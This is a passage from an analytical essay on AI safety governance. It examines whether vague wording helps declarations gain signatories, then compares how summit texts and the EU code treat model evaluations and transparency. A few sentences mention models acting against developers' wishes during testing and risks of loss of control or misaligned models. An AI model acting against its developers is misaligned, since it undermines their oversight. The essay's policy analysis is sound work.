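Prothro and Grigg also chose hard cases. Five of the ten statements were about Communists or Black candidates for mayor, when many Americans feared Communists and many white voters refused Black people equal rights. The speech about public ownership divided voters much less than the speech about Communism. If they had asked whether a man could make a speech in favour of cheaper bus fares, almost everyone would surely have said yes, although that question is just as specific. Specific questions divided voters when they were about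 something voters already disagreed on.

The question format may also have widened the gap. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five abstract statements but to only four of the ten specific ones. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would therefore have raised the consensus on the abstract statements and lowered it on the specific ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because voters were also badly split on three of those four specific statements.

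People don't always endorse abstract principles almost unanimously. When UMass Lowell put nearly the same principles to American adults in 2017, 75% agreed that public officials should be chosen by majority vote and 16% were uncertain. For the right of minorities to seek majority support, 62% agreed and 29% were uncertain. Even excluding those who were uncertain, agreement was about 88% and 86%. The 1960 and 2017 surveys covered different populations and offered different answers, so the results don't show that Americans had become less democratic. They do suggest that some of the 1960 consensus came from asking people to agree or disagree. Governments at a summit face a similarly limited choice, because they cannot sign a declaration as "uncertain".

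*Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, a 1979 critique by Joseph Femia, credits the 1960 survey with making a murky subject somewhat clearer, but points out that it covered only two small cities. The sample may have understated disagreement in the country as a whole, because Prothro and Grigg deliberately chose registered voters in places with many highly educated people, expecting this to favour consensus.

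### What AI experts agreed on in 2023

The closest equivalent for AI safety is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey that Jonas Schuett and colleagues published in May 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. They sent it to 92 experts from academia, civil society and AGI labs (companies trying to build artificial general intelligence), and 51 replied. The experts rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what those companies should do. On average, they agreed with all 50.

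Ninety-eight percent of respondents supported each of five practices: risk assessments before deployment, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, safety restrictions on how people use models, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These look much like the measures that governments later endorsed.

The statements were more specific than "AI should be safe", because they named a practice and usually specified when a company should carry it out. But they left out several of the six details. An expert could support outside audits before deployment without deciding what would count as passing, who would see the report, or whether a company could release a model that had failed. The 98% figure therefore shows that nearly all of those experts agreed on the type of action, but not that they had the same audit in mind.

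The 98% support for audits also doesn't show that the missing details produced the agreement. The experts may have supported audits because almost any competent audit would be better than none. To test this, a researcher could randomly give half the experts the short statement and the other half a version that specifies the test, who receives the results and what happens if a system fails. If support fell from 98% to 60%, the short statement must have hidden disagreement. If it fell only to 95%, the missing details would matter much less.

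Such an experiment would need more than one detailed version of each measure. One expert may reject a 30-day audit because she wants 90 days, and another because he wants no audit. Counting both as opponents would make audits look unpopular, even though the first expert wants a stricter rule.

### Vagueness in public deliberation

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help people agree, and tested this on two datasets from public discussions. The first came from Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements about a question and vote on each other's. The software sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and it found two main groups in all four conversations the researchers used.

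One conversation, from 2015, was about how Taiwan should regulate Uber and similar services. The other three took place in 2022 as part of Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy and covered consumption, housing and energy. The researchers gave each statement a DELTA score from simulated readers and a "bridging" score, which is the share of people who agreed with it in whichever group liked it less. A statement supported by 80% of one group and 30% of the other has a bridging score of 0.30, while one supported by 60% and 55% scores 0.55, even though its average support is only slightly higher.

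More ambiguous statements did not have significantly higher bridging scores in any of the four conversations, as they should if ambiguity wins agreement from opposing sides. This result comes from the main analysis, which kept only statements that at least a fifth of each group had responded to.

The researchers then repeated the calculation with stricter and looser minimums for how many people had responded. The correlation stayed near zero in the conversations about Uber and consumption. In the housing conversation it was weakly negative, at about −0.15, but only with no minimum, when some scores rested on a handful of votes. In the energy conversation it was negative at every cutoff, and at cutoffs from 10% to 40% it was statistically significant, ranging from −0.14 to −0.30. One conversation in four is weak evidence, and Dong and colleagues call it suggestive. But no conversation had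 a stable positive correlation, which the compromise theory requires.

The method could easily have missed a weak effect, but it would be surprising if a moderately strong positive effect existed in all four conversations and left no stable trace in any of them. If the simulated scores matched human ones no better here than in the campus speech check, where the correlation was 0.48, and the errors were random, a true correlation of 0.4 between ambiguity and bridging would appear in the data as about 0.19. With only 63 statements, as in the Uber analysis, a correlation of 0.19 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other three analyses had 91, 126 and 133 statements, which makes detection more likely but not certain.

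Another problem is that a language model translated every statement from Chinese or German into English before the scoring. Translators often have to choose between meanings that the original left open, so some statements that seemed clear to the simulated readers may have been ambiguous to the people who voted on them.

The second set of data came from tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues built to write statements a divided group might jointly endorse. In April and May 2023, a representative sample of people in the UK met in groups of about five to discuss questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage or rejoin the European Union. Each participant wrote an opinion, and the system drafted four candidate statements. The participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7 and ranked all four. They then criticised the top-ranked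 statement, and the system wrote four revised versions for another vote.

Dong and colleagues scored the winning statements for ambiguity and looked at the groups that started out divided, with at least one person in favour and one against. This left 203 rounds of discussion and 1,706 ratings. More ambiguous statements received significantly fewer "strongly agree" ratings, while "slightly agree" and neutral ratings together rose by about as much. The share of people who disagreed changed only modestly. Ambiguity therefore seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without persuading opponents.

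A possible reason, which Dong and colleagues suggest for the Pol.is results, is that people want to know what a proposal would involve. A supporter of a higher minimum wage may be disappointed by a statement saying that wages should be "fair", and an opponent may suspect that it really means a higher minimum wage.

However, this analysis covers only the top-ranked statement in each round, so it cannot show whether ambiguous drafts tended to beat clear ones. Comparing all four candidate statements in each round would be a better test, and the participants' ratings needed to do this already exist.

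### Do these findings apply to summit declarations?

The results from public deliberation are correlational, as Dong and colleagues point out, and don't account for other features of the statements, such as length or extreme language, that could affect support. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that ambiguity may sometimes help with "elite bargaining". Declarations on AI are bargains among elites, and they differ from online votes in several ways that probably matter.

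Most of the ambiguity in a Pol.is conversation is accidental, as when someone types a short statement about heating or taxis that happens to be unclear. A diplomat chooses loose wording for the exact point on which the parties disagree and leaves the rest of the text alone. Resolution 242, for example, is precise on many points. Random vagueness could therefore be useless or even off-putting, even if carefully placed vagueness wins signatures.

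The alternatives also differ. A participant who dislikes one statement about energy can vote for another a minute later. At a summit, the alternative to a vague clause on testing may be a declaration without one, or no declaration, so a government that would much prefer a precise rule may still prefer a vague one to nothing.

Signing is also an all-or-nothing decision. In the British data, ambiguous statements moved people from strong to slight agreement, or to neutrality. If a government signs anything it slightly agrees with, vague wording could make a declaration less popular with everyone who signs it without changing the list of signatories. To add signatories, vague wording has to move somebody from refusal to acceptance, and the British data contain little sign of such a shift.

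A minister who signs gets a photograph and a place at the next meeting, apart from anything in the text. When the text is vague, signing commits a government to little, so these benefits may be enough to persuade one that is indifferent to the measure or mildly against it. The British participants gave private ratings and had no such reward.

Officials and company lawyers, however, read texts more carefully than members of the public do. They should therefore be less likely to overlook the other side's interpretation, and more likely to be gambling deliberately when they sign a vague text. They may also distrust a vague clause more than a citizen would, because they can imagine a rival using it against them. A company that fears an aggressive regulator, for example, has good reason to prefer a precise rule to a duty to be "responsible".

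The direct evidence about elites comes mostly from individual cases. Stubb left the form of a new AI institution open to keep signatories on board, and Resolution 242 passed without making clear whether Israel had to withdraw from all the territories it had occupied. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the reverse process, which they call coalition fracture, in which people who could work together because a term was vague split once its meaning is fixed. In one of their examples, policymakers who had been able to pursue several objectives at once must choose a single explicit one because a machine-learning model requires it. They use this to illustrate a risk and do not measure how often coalitions break up.

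People are more likely to remember vague texts that passed than a vague draft that failed because one party wanted to know what it was agreeing to, so the examples that come to mind can mislead. Quebec's 1995 independence referendum could be read either way. Dong and colleagues note that its wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would mandate, and that Yes lost by about one percentage point. The wording may have attracted voters who would have rejected outright independence, and it may also have put off voters who wanted to know what they were approving. Canada's parliament evidently worried about unclear questions, because in 2000 it gave the House of Commons the power to judge whether a future referendum question was clear enough.

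It is fairly likely that vague wording helps a summit host keep governments that are lukewarm about a measure, because they give up less by signing. There is much less reason to think it wins over governments that oppose the measure. If many governments sign an AI document with a loose clause on evaluations, some probably want testing and others just don't mind the word. The list of signatories doesn't show how many governments are in each group.

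## What do the documents mean by "evaluations"?

Seven of the eight documents compared earlier support evaluations. If their signatories mean much the same thing by "evaluations", the testing clauses should agree on most of the six details, even if their wording differs. The clauses agree that the companies developing the most powerful models must act, but they differ a lot on the other details, and most leave out what a company has to do when a test goes badly.

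Almost any declaration looks vague beside a law, and the European Union's rules show how exact a law on testing can be. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how to do these evaluations. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law, and the Commission can fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

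### The clauses side by side

In the table, quotation marks show the documents' own words, and "blank" means that the clause omits the detail. The White House accord has no real testing clause, so its blanks show what it lacks as a rule about testing models. The Singapore Consensus puts no duty on developers.

| Text | Who must act | On which models | When | Test or threshold | Who sees the result | What follows |
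|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" | "unusually powerful" systems | blank | blank | blank | blank |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | the signatory companies | models that match or exceed the most advanced | before deployment; "as appropriate", before and during training | thresholds that each company sets | the public, minus sensitive details; "trusted actors" get more | no development or deployment if the company can't keep risk below its threshold |
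| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | researchers and their funders | general-purpose AI | blank | better tests, such as uplift studies (2026) | blank | blank |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 | companies; independent assessors | frontier models | "pre-deployment" | blank | assessors with "sufficient access" | no threshold for government action |
| White House accord, 2026 | the signatory companies | blank | blank | "robust internal controls" | an outside auditor, who checks promises | blank |
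| Paris Call, 2026 | developers; "qualified independent evaluators" | "frontier models" | "across the model lifecycle", where national standards exist | a common framework, still to be written | the public, for "non-sensitive findings" | blank |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | providers; outside evaluators, with exceptions | models with systemic risk | before sale; lighter tests during development | four named risks, with limits that each company sets | the EU's AI Office | the company proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |

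The first two columns vary least. In every text that deals with companies, the developer has to act, and the models are nearly always "frontier" ones, though signatories can still disagree about which models those are. The Seoul companies defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced ones available, so a model can drop out of the category when a competitor releases something better. The EU instead uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which more models cross as training runs grow.

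The Paris Call does not define a frontier model, but its promises most relevant to testing come under the heading "Developers of frontier models". According to Government.nl, the signatories include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Hugging Face, which is best known as a platform for sharing models. Some of the companies could sign the whole text and reasonably think that these promises applied to somebody else.

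The clauses have not become steadily more exact over time, and different groups of signatories have been specific about different details. In 2024 the Seoul companies said what they would do about an unacceptable risk, but left each company to set its own thresholds. The companies that signed the Paris Call two and a half years later did not say what they would do, although they cite the Seoul commitments as a foundation. The leaders who signed the September call made testing compulsory in principle, but did not say what result would count as a pass.

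The 2025 Singapore Consensus calls for better tests before anyone decides what to require, and for secure ways to let outsiders examine a model without leaking it. A government can share these aims and still have no view on whether a company should have to test its models next year.

### Before release, before internal use or during training?

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. Its engineers start using the model to write code in February, selected customers get a preview in April, an outside team tests it in May, and the public gets it in June.

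The company tested the model a month before its public launch, a month after the preview, and three months after its own staff began using it. Whether that was testing "before deployment" depends on which of these counts as deployment, and the phrase in the September call, "mandatory pre-deployment testing", could refer to any of them.

The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company in the example would have kept this promise, on the loosest reading of "deployment", if it had decided that an earlier assessment wasn't appropriate. The Bletchley signatories wanted developers to consider safety "across the AI lifecycle", but they didn't say when the testing itself should happen.

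The EU code is more exact. A company must complete a full evaluation before it places a model on the European market, and it must run lighter tests during development at points it sets in advance. These points can depend, for example, on how much computing power the training has used or who has access to the model. The first use by staff would be an obvious choice, but the company could choose other points. So even the most concrete of these documents leaves companies a good deal of discretion over internal use.

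The timing of tests matters because some dangers arise before release. Outsiders usually can't misuse a model until the company releases it or someone steals it, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes can do so earlier, on the developer's own computers. The incidents that the September leaders cited happened during testing, so a rule that companies must test models before release would not have prevented them. To address them, the leaders would have needed a clause on how securely companies run their tests.

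In the Paris document, developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". The sentence about independent evaluators doesn't mention training or internal use, so a company could fairly argue that it did not agree to outside evaluation before internal use. A government could answer that another clause refers to evaluation "across the model lifecycle", which would include training and internal use.

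### Who does the testing

Developers know their models best and can test them early and cheaply. They also lose money if a test delays a launch. An outside evaluator has less reason to go easy on a model, but can only test what the company lets it see, and may depend on the company for its next contract. A government institute doesn't depend on company contracts, but it still needs the company to give it access.

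At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised that their risk assessments would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and they listed their home governments as one possible evaluator among several. A column in Deccan Herald is therefore too generous to Seoul when it credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits with specific commitments from large AI companies to test their systems with a new network of government institutes. The column complains that the 2025 Paris summit produced hazy goals such as "trustworthy" AI.

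The description fits Bletchley better because of a separate statement on safety testing, not the declaration. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies backed this statement, agreeing that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. China had endorsed the declaration but was not in this group. The more specific text had fewer governments behind it, as the vagueness explanation predicts. This is weak evidence, because the host governments may not have wanted to discuss national security tests with China, however the statement was worded.

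In the September call, the leaders wanted independent assessment by qualified people with "sufficient access to assess risks". "Sufficient" is vague, but the phrase ties access to a purpose, so evaluators could argue that they were given too little. If they can only type questions into the public version of a chatbot, they will mostly learn how often it refuses. To find out what it could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, they need a version without them, and if they didn't get one, they could point to the risk they were unable to assess. The EU code addresses this problem more directly by asking companies to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

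The Paris Call includes two different promises about outside testing. In the first, all signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, together with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In the second, developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but with four qualifications: "where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could cite the last qualification as a reason to change nothing.

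The text doesn't make clear which promise takes priority. A company lawyer would say the sentence written specifically for developers governs what developers must do. An official could say "we" includes the companies, so the strict promise applies to them too. No court will settle this, because the text isn't binding. The strict promise also depends on standards that a country may not have. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the United States did not, and the clause doesn't specify whether a company should follow the authorities in its home country or in each country where people use its models.

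People who summarised the Call described the promise on testing quite differently.

- President Macron, whose post NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates, announced "commitments from everyone" on better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models.
- ABC Color, which drew on the Élysée's communiqué, reported that developers had agreed to facilitate evaluation by qualified independent experts, and mentioned none of the qualifications.
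- The Canadian technology publication BetaKit reported that the companies would permit "some independent testing".

BetaKit's version is closest to the developers' clause, and Macron's is closer to the clause about strict compliance. This fits the vagueness explanation, in which different readers find different commitments in a loose text. But Macron was promoting his own summit in a short post, and he might have left out the qualifications even if the text had been clear.

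Comparing the September and November texts gives stronger evidence about why the wording loosened. In September, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway asked for mandatory testing before deployment. Seven weeks later, the same five countries signed the Paris Call alongside AI companies, and its sentence on outside testing included "where appropriate". The governments presumably still wanted mandatory tests, but the companies that would have to comply were now signing too. That looks like Underdal's law, with the companies as the least enthusiastic parties. The governments also gave up little formally, since the November text refers to the September call by name and doesn't withdraw its demand.

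The official copies of the Paris Call differ slightly. In the Élysée and Dutch versions, signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification". The word appears in the introduction, so leaving it out changes no promise, and the Canadian government may have published an earlier draft. Canada's list of signatories names six countries and is marked as still being updated, while the Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

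### What happens after a bad result

A test can constrain a company only if somebody has decided which results are bad and what the company must then do. The Seoul companies came closest to this among the signatories of the voluntary texts, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

The promise is clear, but each company chooses its own threshold, so two companies could get identical results and make opposite decisions without either breaking its promise. Companies were supposed to take account of advice from governments when setting their thresholds and to fit them to any relevant international agreements, but there were no such agreements on AI risk limits when the companies signed.

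Under the EU code, too, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable under limits it wrote itself. The main difference is that the company must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which can challenge it. The code also names four risks that every signatory must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

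The Paris signatories chose similar priorities. They want a common framework for evaluation, focused particularly on dangerous misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which is a form of transparency. The framework and repository are both plans. The framework "would be supported by" common standards and tools, and the repository "could encompass" testing protocols and results. The common format could make companies' results comparable for the first time, but nobody is required to act on the comparison.

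The developers promised to have "fail-safe mechanisms", meaning the ability to shut a model down, but they did not say that a test result, or anything else, would oblige them to use it. BetaKit reported more broadly that companies would shut down their systems when things went wrong. The promise also covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. In the same part of the text, developers acknowledge that people may remove the safeguards from such models.

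Government testers have avoided filling this gap. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, the government said the institute would not declare models safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. This was sensible for a small new body without legal powers, and an official certificate might have encouraged too much confidence in immature tests. It also left companies to decide what to do with the findings.

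Companies seem willing to accept some form of prior approval, which the Paris Call lacks, for AI that children use. At about the same time as the Paris Call, France was preparing a charter on children and AI, whose signatories would include OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron said that companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before models reached children. The charter could still turn out to be loose, because accepting the principle leaves open who would certify a model and what would make it fail.

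### What government testers agree on

The Paris signatories want the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to help make testing methods and results "more comparable". The network connects the public bodies that test models in several countries, and began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2026 it issued a statement that separated points of consensus about evaluations from open questions. By the time the Paris signatories agreed on the "absolute necessity" of rigorous evaluation standards, the network had already acknowledged that parts of the method were unsettled.

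The testers' first joint exercises were modest. In late 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on academic knowledge, its tendency to make up facts and its command of different languages. None of these tests measured catastrophic risk. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, including on cybersecurity tasks, but the organisers were more interested in comparing methods than in judging the models.

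Small choices in testing methods can change an evaluation's result a great deal. Suppose a model has an independent 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will measure a 10% success rate. If another tester allows ten attempts and counts any success, the rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If two countries used these methods with the same 50% limit, one would clear the model and the other would block it, even though both testers were honest and competent.

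Ten attempts are more realistic than one if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but not if a failed attempt sets off an alarm. Testers also have to choose how long to let a model work, which tools to give it and how hard to try to draw out its abilities. Under the EU code, companies should match the effort that realistic attackers would make, but people can disagree about what a realistic attacker would do.

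Even if the institutes settled all this, their governments might still want different rules. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). These positions are compatible, because countries can agree on how to measure a danger and still set different limits, as they do with car speeds. But a company that signed a text in favour of common evaluations might expect one set of requirements and, judging by Takaichi's remark, could face several.

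### The missing shared limits

TVC News reports that after the 2024 Seoul summit, governments and companies agreed that the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, would define thresholds at which risks would require an international response. The Paris summit did not define them, and the Paris Call of November 2026 doesn't contain any thresholds either.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Call "lacks teeth". The article's summary notes the absence of shared risk limits, a long-standing concern of CeSIA's. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA argues for an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would set common red lines and check whether companies respected them. Red lines are things that no AI system or developer may do. CeSIA expects companies to abandon or get round voluntary principles.

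CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* also criticizes the EU's binding rules. It compares AI models with pressure cookers and sacks of cement, which manufacturers can't sell in Europe without certification by an outside body. But the AI Act lets developers evaluate themselves against limits of "acceptable risk" that they have set, and does not require independent evaluation.

CeSIA is right about the limits, but the code of practice complicates the point about independent evaluation. Companies that sign the code promise to use qualified outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. One is for a model that is similar to or safer than one already shown to be acceptable, and the other is for cases in which the company searched properly and couldn't find anyone qualified. Few people are qualified to test for loss of control, so companies may be able to use the second exception quite often. A company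 that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

On the day of the meeting, before this complaint appeared, Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that he would support European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. He described the effort as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI. On this view, the Call is a first step and the limits can come later. That is a reasonable defence of a first agreement, but the Seoul signatories had also left the limits for later, and the Call has no timetable for writing its common framework.

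A better defence is that common limits would be premature while testers can't produce comparable numbers. If two institutes can honestly report 10% and 65% for the same model, a treaty with a 50% limit would treat companies unequally, and companies would look for the institute with the most lenient method. The common format in the Paris Call could help prepare for common limits by showing how far results differ and why.

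Governments don't need a precise measure of danger to agree on a limit. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations is a crude guide to how dangerous a model is, but companies can still use it to see whether the rules cover them. Governments could also agree on a procedure, such as a rule that no company may release a model until an independent team has finished testing it and has seen the company's response to its findings. The leaders who signed the September call came closest to this when they asked for mandatory testing and independent assessment, but no AI company signed it.

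## What do the documents mean by "transparency"?

Signatories who ask for evaluations disagree about the details, but nearly all of them want somebody to test a model. Signatories who ask for transparency may not even want the same kind of action, because the word covers at least four measures:

- Labelling: a company tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, or marks the text, pictures and video that its system produced.
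- Explanation: a company helps people understand why a system gave a particular output, for example by showing its sources or how confident it is.
- Open release: a developer publishes a model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so that outsiders can download, run and alter it.
- Risk disclosure: a developer reports what a model can do, which dangers it has found and how the tests went, either to a regulator or to the public.

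A company can do any of these without the others. California, for example, has separate laws for two of them. The AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to help people recognise AI-generated content, which is labelling. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which is risk disclosure. A developer that labelled all its model's pictures but published nothing about the model's dangers would obey the 2024 law and break the 2025 one.

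OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have disclosed nearly opposite things about their models. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long account of the dangers testers had found in GPT-4, including the model's answers to questions about dangerous chemicals. It withheld the model's size, training data and weights, citing competition and safety. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, anyone could download the weights, and users could read the reasoning the model wrote out before each answer. But the accompanying paper did not report tests for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek added a safety assessment when the journal *Nature* published a revised version that September. A supporter of open release would call DeepSeek the more transparent company, while a safety regulator would probably choose OpenAI.

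Open release can also defeat the purpose of risk disclosure, because a regulator that learns of a danger can't get a model withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### The ethics guidelines of the 2010s

The same confusion arose before the AI summits. In the second half of the 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them to find out whether a global agreement was emerging. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

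The guidelines called for companies to disclose very different things. Some asked for source code, and others asked for information about how a system used data, what its limits were, who was responsible for it or how much money had been invested in it. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while some valued it for legal reasons, for building trust or for democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Each kind of organisation seems to have favoured the form of transparency that suited it, as we would expect if the term recurs because it is vague.

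However, the figure of 73 depends partly on how Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents. They counted terms such as explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency, so a guideline that asked only for understandable systems would count even if it never used the word "transparency". Some of the disagreement they found may be between people who used different words for different things, which could happen even if none of those words were vague. The guidelines were also separate documents, so a company that published its own principles had not agreed to anybody else's.

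They also mention a reason transparency might recur that is unrelated to vagueness, namely that it is less an ethical principle than a condition for achieving other principles. Anyone who wants to check whether a system is fair, is safe or protects private data needs information about it. This is a version of the robustness explanation, since information would help people deal with whichever harm they fear. But it has to be the right information. A rejected job applicant can't learn from source code why a system turned her down, and a regulator can't learn from a chatbot's label whether the model can help make a pathogen.

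Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, was more pessimistic about the guidelines. Their principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, but he argues that AI development lacks several things that medicine has. Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient, and their profession has a long history of deciding what counts as good conduct. They have tested ways of applying their principles, such as ethics committees, and can lose their licences for ignoring those principles. AI developers, users and the people affected by AI have no comparable common aim, so they can agree only on abstract statements. Their disagreements appear when somebody tries to apply these statements, and Mittelstadt warns against mistaking "high-level compromise" for real consensus.

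He also argues that support for a principle doesn't transfer to the particular rules people derive from it. Even if every government endorsed transparency, somebody would still have to argue on the merits for publishing model weights, or for any other measure on the list above.

Mittelstadt's main examples are "fairness" and "dignity", which people with different political beliefs may dispute indefinitely. "Transparency" is easier to make precise. A drafter who means risk disclosure can write "publish the test results", which removes most of the ambiguity. So when drafters write only "transparency", either they didn't think about what it meant or somebody preferred to leave it ambiguous.

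Loose shared terms can still help people discuss the same subject. *From What to How* (2019) compares five sets of principles, including those of the European Commission, the OECD and a group in Beijing. It describes the consensus among them as fragile, because each set used slightly different terms and nobody could guarantee that they meant the same thing. But it also argues that people would find it harder to design AI together without this common framework.

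### The transparency clauses side by side

The table covers seven texts that governments or companies have agreed to since 2023. It has no column for consequences because none of the clauses sets one for a worrying report or for refusing to publish a report. "Blank" again means the signatories left the detail out.

| Text | Meaning | Who must act | On which models | When | What they disclose | Who sees it |
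|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | risk disclosure, labelling and some explanation | organisations that develop advanced AI | the most advanced systems | at each significant new release | capabilities, limits and test results | the public, including users |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | mainly risk disclosure | "all relevant actors" | those with potentially harmful capabilities | blank | plans for dealing with those capabilities | blank |
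| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | risk disclosure | the signatory companies | frontier models | blank | how they carry out their other promises | the public, minus sensitive details; governments may get more |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | unclear | blank | "AI" in general | blank | blank | blank |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | open release, if any | blank | open-source AI | blank | code, by implication | anyone, by implication |
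| Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 | risk disclosure | companies; governments | frontier models | blank | safety protocols | blank |
| Paris Call, 2026 | risk disclosure | "Developers of frontier models" | frontier models | blank | "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" | blank; the public for "non-sensitive findings" |

The Hiroshima code, one of the two oldest texts, is the most exact. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, released it as voluntary guidance for companies two days before the Bletchley summit. It asks companies to publish a "transparency report" for each significant new release, including the results of red teaming, and to make the report clear enough for users to interpret the system's output. A separate provision covers labelling, including watermarks and similar techniques. The code therefore keeps several meanings of transparency separate,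 and it was specific enough for the OECD to build a reporting scheme on it later.

The Bletchley signatories asked for "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. A company could meet this request by publishing a plan to test whether its model helps people make bioweapons, without ever publishing the results. It could also decide for itself what was appropriate in its context. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories listed "transparency and explainability" among many matters that need attention, and there "transparency" is closer in meaning to explanation.

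The September 2026 call has a similar gap. According to Hindustan Times, the leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols and asked governments to improve transparency as they coordinate their standards. A protocol sets out what a company intends to do, so a company can publish one without revealing any results. The leaders partly made up for this by asking for independent evaluators, who would see more than the public does.

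The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Paris, February 2025) is the vaguest. The signatories list "transparent" among seven adjectives for the AI they want, and promise to "continue the work on AI transparency" without identifying the work. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that drafting a text with so many countries often leads to a very weak statement. She thought that "sustainable" and "inclusive" had no meaning without a shared understanding of them. The same is true of "transparent", though she didn't mention it.

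The loose wording did not get everyone to sign. Britain refused, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Davies that countries had not signed because the statement was weak. That explanation fits Britain better than the United States, whose vice-president had used the summit to warn against too much regulation.

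### The promise in the Paris Call

The November 2026 Paris Call uses the word "transparency" only once, in its introduction, where the signatories say they want "immediate results" on it. (They also want "transparent reporting lines", but those are to protect researchers inside companies.) In the promise itself, as published by Government.nl, developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks".

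The promise to disclose a model's risks is firmer than the promise to allow outside testing. A company could defend refusing outside tests by calling them inappropriate, but the qualifications that make this possible don't apply to disclosure.

The developers do not say when they will disclose the risks, or whether they will disclose them to the public, a regulator or paying customers. They also set no minimum amount of detail, so a single paragraph might be enough to keep the promise.

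The phrase "known risks" creates a further problem, because a company that runs few tests knows of few risks. Suppose one company tests its model for six months and finds four serious dangers, while a rival tests for a week and finds none. If both keep the promise, the careful company publishes the more alarming report. The disclosure promise therefore depends on the testing promise, which the signatories hedged heavily.

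The plan to publish only "non-sensitive findings" from evaluations is open to abuse. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to give instructions for a pathogen would help criminals do the same. But a company may be tempted to call an embarrassing result sensitive, and the signatories did not say who decides what counts as sensitive. Global News suggests that the planned standard format would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often issue about their own models. It could be, if every company had to fill in all the same entries.

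### The dispute over "open"

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi is the clearest example of a leader who reads open release into "transparency". At the Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired, he called for AI applications built on open-source programs that anybody can download and alter. According to Aktuálně.cz, he said that such models would guarantee greater transparency. A year later India hosted the next summit, where 88 countries and regional bodies, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The signatories agreed that open-source AI can contribute to "scalability, replicability, and adaptability". These are mostly economic benefits, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish anything, so it counts as a transparency measure only for readers who already share Modi's view that open-source models bring transparency.

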